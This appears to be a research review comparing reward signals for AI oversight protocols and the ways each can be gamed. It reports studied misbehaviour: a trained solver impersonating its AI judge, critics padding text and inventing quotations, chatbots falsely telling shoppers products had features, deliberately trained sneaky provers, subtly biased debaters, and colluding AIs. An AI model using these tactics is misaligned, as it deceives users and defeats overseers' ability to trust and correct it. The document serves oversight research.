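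A small experiment with Llama models suggests that giving judges a way to check claims doesn't necessarily help, even if judges do better when they check them. Two debaters had a page-long description of a fictional world that the judge couldn't see, and one of them defended a wrong answer to a question about it. Before giving a verdict, the judge could ask another model a limited number of times whether the description supported a claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates per cell except where noted.

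| Checks allowed | Judge as large as the debaters | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

With one check, the larger judge made 28 mistakes instead of 6. It often tested something the honest debater had said and got a misleading "no". In one case, the description said a government had paid a penalty, without mentioning any dispute. The judge asked whether the text stated that it had paid "without dispute", and the checker said no. The judge then held that answer against the honest debater, who had been essentially right.

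The smaller judge mostly failed in another way. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, found that it was true, and concluded that this debater was more trustworthy. The check helped the debater palter, or mislead with a true statement, because it confirmed the fact but not its relevance to the question.

The first problem is partly the checker's fault, and a better design could reduce it. The increase for the smaller judge with one check may also be chance. But the timing of the checks probably matters. The judge ran them after the debate, so the honest debater couldn't object that the answer was misleading or the confirmed fact irrelevant. In Khan's debates, the verified quotes appeared during the argument, so the other side could respond. Twenty checks did no harm in the few debates that allowed them, which suggests that the danger lies in seeing only a small,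 unrepresentative part of the evidence.

### Training on the verdict

Unlike these experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) trained a model to win debates before an AI judge, using competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. The trained model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

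In the ordinary version, which resembles a consultancy without questions, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that called its answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If the solver earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

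Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and wrote comments in which it impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it increasingly accepted the solver's steps.

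With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy held up.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% | Stayed near its peak on new problems |

The gain in peak accuracy is only about two points, or 45% of the gap to training on known answers. Stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop the ordinary version.

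However, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. When the researchers first trained it without a length limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will learn to hack the judge unless developers add restrictions like these.

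Instructions made little difference to what the critic learned. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. It still learned to object, because it earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution. Its objections were often about skipped steps but sometimes about trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem. Training could also override instructions in ways that helped the developer. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy still recovered during training.

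When the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique, although both sides also used more capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, the extra reply made no difference, which is consistent with the May finding that rebuttals add little. So replying to a false objection helps mainly when the judge can't tell on its own that the objection is false.

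The researchers then used the correct answers to test what the critic could learn. It learned to label solutions right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the weaker judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. The critic also had a harder task than an ordinary critic, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

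## Which judge signal should an oversight protocol reward, and how can each be gamed?

Kenton and colleagues got their best reward signal from known correct answers. Without those answers, a supervisor has to reward a judge's reaction, and the AI will learn the easiest way to produce it.

How much a judge's mistakes damage training depends mostly on whether the AI can cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers, including answer-matching programs, software tests and language models that act as judges. In one study, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random 40% of math questions. Their model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, although a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Egashira and colleagues made an otherwise accurate checker accept wrong answers that contained the word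 "python". The model trained with this checker ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without the flaw.

A judge who errs at random 40% of the time accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so right answers still earn more reward on average. The 20-point gap measures how well the verdicts track the truth, and random errors shrink this gap but don't eliminate it. If the AI finds a phrase that always wins approval, however, right and wrong answers containing that phrase earn the same reward, and the AI can add it to every answer.

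### Informativeness ratings and delayed feedback

An AI rewarded for seeming informative would learn to make many claims, choose ones the judge hasn't heard, and support what she already suspects. The easiest way to do this is to invent claims, since a made-up statistic takes no research and can fit the judge's suspicions exactly.

The closest evidence from training concerns customer satisfaction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Each shopper needed a feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. They scored the true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,500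 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,200 would score 0.8.

A larger language model played the shopper and rated the service right after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero. One trained chatbot told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

The researchers then changed only the timing of the rating, so that the shopper rated the service after making a choice and seeing a simulation of what happened next. Satisfaction and true benefit now rose together. In a separate study with real people, chatbots trained this way also left users better off and more satisfied.

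The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues show that the method still helps if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on the conversation, so that a false claim about a television can't change the simulated television.

A supervisor could apply the same idea by waiting until a fact-checker has gone through the AI's claims before asking judges how much they learned. The AI can still game delayed feedback by earning rewards for harmful answers when the judge never discovers the harm. A shopper who buys a suitable but overpriced television, for example, may never learn that a cheaper one was available. Liang's results were better when shoppers saw all the relevant information afterward than when they saw only part of it. Some consequences also take years to appear, which is too slow for training.

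### Quality ratings and prover-verifier training

When raters score quality, the model learns to write long, polished answers. The easiest way for it to cheat is to present a wrong answer in the style of a good argument. Sometimes it doesn't need an argument at all. Gupta and Joshi describe model judges that approved a response containing only a colon, and a training run in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them.

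In another experiment from their review, researchers trained a model against a checker that scored each step of its reasoning, then rephrased the model's answers. The rephrasing removed 43% of the reward the model had gained, so much of the improvement was in the wording. A developer could easily run a similar test by rewriting every argument in the same plain style, at the same length, before anyone rates it. That would remove much of the benefit of polish, but it wouldn't help a judge notice a plausible falsehood.

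Prover-verifier training is meant to make a model's arguments easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made more mistakes than they did with solutions the model wrote before the training.

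The researchers then gave the model, which they call the prover, two roles. Each round of training had two steps:

1. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practiced both roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

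Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, even though the verifier used in training was only a small model. In a pilot test with some design flaws, people got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions. The method therefore also produces a model skilled at deception, which is useful for testing judges but would be dangerous to release.

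The training needs an answer key because the prover's reward depends on whether its solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for being convincing, as a quality rating does, and counted the attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Those built with a hundredth resisted every attack after the first round, at least for as long as the researchers kept trying.

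Making solutions checkable also lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the 2024 model was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They propose training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Their two-part system got 56.9% of test problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while their version of the older method got 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

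### Belief change and scoring rules

Rewarding an AI for changing the judge's beliefs teaches an AI with an assigned side to argue for that side by any means that works, whether or not the side is true. If the AI can choose its side, it has a reason to argue against whatever the judge believes most strongly, because that is where her belief can change the most.

The obvious repair is to reward the judge's belief in the true answer. The exact formula matters, because rewarding the probability itself would encourage exaggeration. A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she really believes. The logarithmic rule is the best-known example:

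score = log₂(probability the judge gives to the true answer)

The score is zero if the judge is certain and right, and becomes more negative as she assigns a lower probability to the right answer. Suppose the AI thinks answer A is 80% likely to be right. The table shows the score it can expect if it leaves the judge with different beliefs.

| Judge's final belief in A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false | AI's expected score |
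|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

The AI does best by bringing the judge to 80%, its own confidence level. Overselling the answer until she reaches 99% is worse than leaving her at 50%. If the reward were simply the probability she gives to the true answer, the AI's expected reward would be 0.79 with her at 99% and 0.68 with her at 80%, so it would do better by overselling.

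Calculating any of these scores requires knowing which answer is true. A developer who can't investigate every question could investigate a random one in 20, chosen after the AI has made its case, and multiply the resulting score by 20. The AI's expected reward would be the same as with a full answer key, although individual rewards would vary much more. But some questions can't be settled at all, and a model that can recognize them may learn to be honest only where an audit is possible.

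In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use scoring rules to compare whole protocols. They run each protocol once with an AI that argues for the true answer and once with an AI that argues for the false answer, then subtract the second score from the first. The difference measures truth-tracking on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the judge gives 80% to the truthful AI's answer and 60% to the lying AI's answer, the difference in natural logarithms is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

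They argue that the usual measure, the judge's accuracy, can be badly misleading. A judge who believes whatever the AI tells her would be highly accurate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose to argue for the right answer on over 90% of a sample of math problems. Yet the AI would earn the same reward for a lie as for the truth, a difference of zero.

In a test on 100 math word problems, debate gave truthful AIs the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone or read a single argument without asking questions. The researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The only judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, so people might respond differently. The researchers scored these results with a squared-error rule instead of the logarithmic one, which gives a score of minus infinity when a judge assigns 0% probability to the correct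 answer.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a way to reward changes of belief without an answer key. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will finally believe about a question. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument to move that belief as far from the prediction as it can, in either direction. The predictor makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. After training, the developer keeps only the predictor.

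Suppose the predictor starts at 50%. The adversary cites a misleading statistic, the prediction rises to 80%, and the adversary earns 30 points. In the next round, it shows that its own statistic was misleading, which lowers the prediction to 45% and earns it another 35. With more training, the predictor learns to account for the rebuttal in advance and stops reacting to the statistic, so the adversary earns nothing by citing it. Ideally, the final prediction is what the person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger compares it to the stable price in a betting market where traders can influence the outcome.

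The adversary is rewarded each time the judge's estimate moves, so one that plans ahead can earn more by revealing its information gradually. Suppose the judge has to estimate how many of 100 hidden coins show heads, and starts at 50. Revealing all the coins at once would move her estimate by about four on average. Revealing them one at a time moves it by half a coin each time, for a total movement of 50. An earlier proposal by Katja Grace, to pay a liar whenever his information changes the buyer's mind, had the same problem.

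Hubinger proposes making the adversary myopic, so that it cares only about the reward for its current message. That would remove its reason to withhold facts, but developers would need a reliable way to confirm that a capable model isn't planning ahead. Hubinger suggests using the predictor to help oversee both models, which works only if the predictor is trustworthy.

The prediction can also settle on a falsehood if the judge finds a false argument more convincing than any reply to it. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as an alternative to contests of persuasion, but in Hubinger's version the outcome still depends on what persuades the judge. The judge's job is also harder than in debate, because she has to reach the right conclusion herself instead of choosing between two arguments.

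### Quizzes and irrelevant facts

If the reward is a quiz score, an AI would learn to teach whatever is likely to be on the quiz. The easiest way to mislead the judge is to teach her true facts that don't affect the decision. An AI arguing that a councillor should approve an old bridge could teach her its age, length and materials but never mention the crack in its main support, so she would get full marks on the quiz and still make the wrong decision.

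More accurate grading doesn't fix this. Senthilkumar (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, trained a small model to explain decisions made by software that controls who may access what. A good explanation gives just enough facts to settle the decision. A program could check this exactly, so the model had no grading errors to exploit. The model still padded its explanations when most of the reward was for including enough facts.

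One fix would be to let an opposing AI write some of the questions after the lesson. An AI arguing against the bridge would surely ask about the crack, so its opponent would lose points by leaving it out. Someone would still need to check the answers, and the opposing AI might ask about trivia to lower the score.

### A right verdict that leaves a false impression

An AI rewarded based on the judge's verdict learns which mistakes the judge makes. In Kenton's experiment, the solver did this by impersonating the judge. The best-tested fix is to add an opponent, but the winner still has some freedom in how it argues, even when the debate ends in the right verdict.

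*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of an AI that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The AI can pick evidence that also hints that poor maintenance caused the damage. Nobody has asked the judge about maintenance, and an opponent who cares only about winning may have no reason to object.

They prove a version of this for a formal debate about a long computation with random steps. In each round, the first debater reports the probability that the next step will produce a 1. The judge tests the report only if the second debater objects, and rejects it if it is off by at least 1/(4*d*). Here *d* is at least 150, and it is larger for computations whose results are more sensitive to small errors. The first debater also wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact, so it adds a small amount Δ to every report for yes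 and subtracts Δ for no.

Their first theorem assumes that the opponent is honest, that both debaters take enough samples to estimate the probabilities well, and that Δ is less than 1/(16*d*). The bias then has almost no effect on the verdict. The debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs a 1.

Another theorem shows that if every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, and the hidden fact is uncertain enough at the start, the debate reveals a minimum amount of information about that fact. This amount grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to learn.

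The trick is very slow. With *d* at 150, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this figure, but a debate of a few dozen rounds is far too short. An AI can send a signal much faster in ordinary language. If an inspector asks for any one safety violation and the AI always picks one committed by the night shift, every answer is correct, but she may conclude that the night shift is careless.

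The theorem is also about information rather than persuasion. A judge who knew how the debater biased its reports could work out the hidden fact from them, but a real judge might not notice the bias. Holland and colleagues only sketch how to model a debater that tries to give the judge a particular false belief.

As a partial repair, they let the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds. When the computation's correct answer is yes, an unbiased debater then wins at least 60% of the time. One with a constant bias of at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking as *W* grows. A cleverer debater could also evade this check by alternating between adding and subtracting, starting with an addition for yes and a subtraction for no, which would keep its average error close to zero.

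A supervisor can look for this kind of steering by asking the judge about related questions before and after the debate. If her view of the night shift has changed after a debate about whether a site is safe, someone should look at how the AI chose its examples.

### Checks that sometimes fail

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also from September 2026, replaces the judge's overall impression with a series of small checks. Suppose an AI tells a conference organizer that a schedule has no conflicts. Before talking with the AI, the organizer lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. She then draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

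The paper allows for mistakes by the organizer. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly. Then:

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

She multiplies these figures together as checks pass and accepts the claim once the product falls to her chosen error limit, such as 5%. The first theorem shows that, with a 5% limit, she will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the AI says and however it adapts to her questions. The theorem assumes that *q* and *c* hold at every point in the conversation.

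The second theorem covers true claims. Let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest AI answers a question adequately. If *n* passed checks are enough for acceptance and the organizer has time for them, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. This formula uses the same *a* and *c* for every check, though the paper lets them vary. Requiring more checks protects better against false claims, but each check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

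The method works well when a single check can catch many errors. In one example, the AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices, and a quick random test catches a wrong result at least half the time. The table compares five such tests with redoing the whole multiplication for the same total effort.

| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong result | Chance of accepting a right result |
|---|---|---|
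| Five quick tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |
| Redoing the multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |

Only the quick tests meet a 5% error limit. These figures rest on unmeasured assumptions about how mentally demanding each method is. If redoing the multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet the limit too.

Random checks do badly when errors are rare. Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements and breaks only one. Each random check has a 5% chance of finding the problem, so even a perfect checker would need 59 passed checks to meet the 5% limit. She could check all 20 requirements instead. If she carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, she needs 60 passed checks, and the theorem guarantees only a 30% chance of accepting a correct schedule.

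The protection against lies doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is, an advantage none of the ratings can offer. But someone has to work out *q* for each kind of task, and nobody can do that for a question such as whether the government should subsidize preschools. The paper's simulations used language models in place of people, so its figures for human reliability are untested.

### Scores that compare AIs with each other

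When no one knows the answer, a developer can still compare what several AIs say. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, propose scoring mutual information, which measures how much one AI's response reveals about another's. Suppose two AIs separately summarize the same set of reports. A third model looks at pairs of summaries, some about the same report and some mismatched, and tries to tell which are which. The score is:

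share of matching pairs recognized + share of mismatched pairs recognized − 1

If the third model correctly labels 80% of the matching pairs and 70% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.5. Guessing scores zero on average.

The argument for this score rests on the data processing inequality. If an AI only omits or distorts what it took from the report, it can't increase the information its summary shares with the other AI's summary, so honest reporting is the best policy as long as the AIs don't coordinate. When Robertson and Koyejo altered responses to fool the evaluator, their method scored 0.70 to 0.77 at detecting bad content, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Model judges that rated quality scored 0.54 to 0.67.

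The method can fail if AIs add shared material that helps nobody. For example, if both summaries began with the report's reference number, they would be easy to match even if the rest were poor. The score also rewards faithfulness to the source, so an accurate summary of a false report scores well.

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a weak model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second AI is to give a particular answer, before and after seeing the first AI's answer:

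score = log₂(probability after) − log₂(probability before)

If the first AI's answer raises the expert's estimate from 30% to 60%, that AI earns one bit. The researchers repeat this for every pair of AIs and average the results. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a confused or dishonest answer is less useful for predicting what others will say.

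The first theorem assumes that all the AIs and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. An AI then can't expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium rewards any AI more. A second theorem lets the starting beliefs differ within a limit, provided that they are drawn independently from the same population. With enough AIs and experts, honesty is then very likely to be almost the best policy.

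To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter judge to rate the answers. In separate tests, model judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times.

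Neither theorem covers AIs that collude. In the retraining experiment, the researchers told only one of the four AIs that supplied answers to deceive, so most of the answers were honest. Shared mistakes are another problem, because a common misconception is a good predictor of what others will say. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges were worth only about two independent votes, which suggests that models often make the same errors.

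### How the signals compare

| Signal | Needs ground truth? | Rewards truth over falsehood? | Known exploit | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness rating | No | No | Invented or obscure claims | Yes |
| Quality rating | No | Only if raters check the facts | Polish and length | Yes |
| Belief change | No | Only if judges resist false claims | Pushing any assigned side | Yes |
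| Verdict on one AI's case | No | As far as the judge can tell | The judge's blind spots | Yes |
| Verdict after a debate | No | Usually, in tests with capable debaters | Tangled arguments, hints about other questions | Yes |
| Quiz score | Yes | Only for the facts on the quiz | True but irrelevant facts | Yes |
| Logarithmic score | Yes, at least for a sample | Yes | Lying where no audit is possible | Yes, for scoring judges |
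| Rating after the consequences | Real or simulated outcomes | Mostly | Harm that stays hidden | Yes |
| Market making | No | If the truth survives every reply | Rationed facts, convincing falsehoods | No |
| Mutual information | No | Rewards faithfulness to a source | Shared filler | No |
| Peer prediction | No | If the AIs don't collude or share errors | Collusion, common misconceptions | No |
| Prover-verifier training | Yes | Yes | Weaknesses of the small verifier | Yes |
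| Random checks | A reliable way to check each part | Yes, within a stated error limit | Problems missing from the list | No |

When audits are possible, the logarithmic score on a random sample is the best choice, because the AI gains nothing by misleading the judge or exaggerating its confidence. When they aren't, the verdict after a debate is the best-supported choice, provided the developer has tested the judge on similar questions with known answers. Ratings of informativeness and quality are poor rewards when the judge can't check the facts.

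### One reward, or several signals that check each other?

A developer could also combine several signals into one reward. The argument against this is that the AI will put its effort into whichever part is easiest to fake. Combining signals can also remove the property that made one of them useful. For example, if the developer adds a bonus for seeming informative to the logarithmic score, an AI that is 80% sure of an answer may earn a higher reward by inventing a statistic that leaves the judge 95% sure.

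The extra signals may be more useful outside the reward, as warnings. Different signals tend to have different weaknesses, so if an AI has learned to exploit one, another may reveal it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple version for AIs that carry out tasks, which compares the AI's claim of success with a fresh grading of the work. A mismatch between the claim and the original score could just mean that the first grader made a mistake, so the new grade helps separate grading errors from lies. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which answers that automatic checkers disagreed about were mostly wrong.

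Treating disagreement between the signals as a warning could help reviewers find more errors with the same number of checks. In an invented example, an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, and the signals disagree on 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones. Checking those 240 answers would find 60 errors, while checking 240 at random would find about 24.

Most of the flagged answers in this example are correct, so disagreement should lead to a check, not a penalty.

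The main objection is that the AI may learn to avoid triggering the warning. If only flagged answers get checked, a falsehood that scores well on every signal goes unchecked, and training will favor such falsehoods. GPT-4o's false case for conspiracy theories already scored well on several signals.

Random checks of the unflagged answers would reduce this incentive. Suppose the developer checks every flagged answer and one in 20 of the others, and makes the penalty for an error 20 times as large when the answer wasn't flagged. The expected penalty for a wrong answer is then the same whether or not it was flagged, so the AI gains nothing by avoiding the flag. In the example, she would check 38 of the 760 unflagged answers, find about two errors, and estimate that the warning had missed about 40. This estimate is very rough, but it would improve with more answers, and a rising number of missed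 errors would suggest that the AI had learned to make the signals agree.
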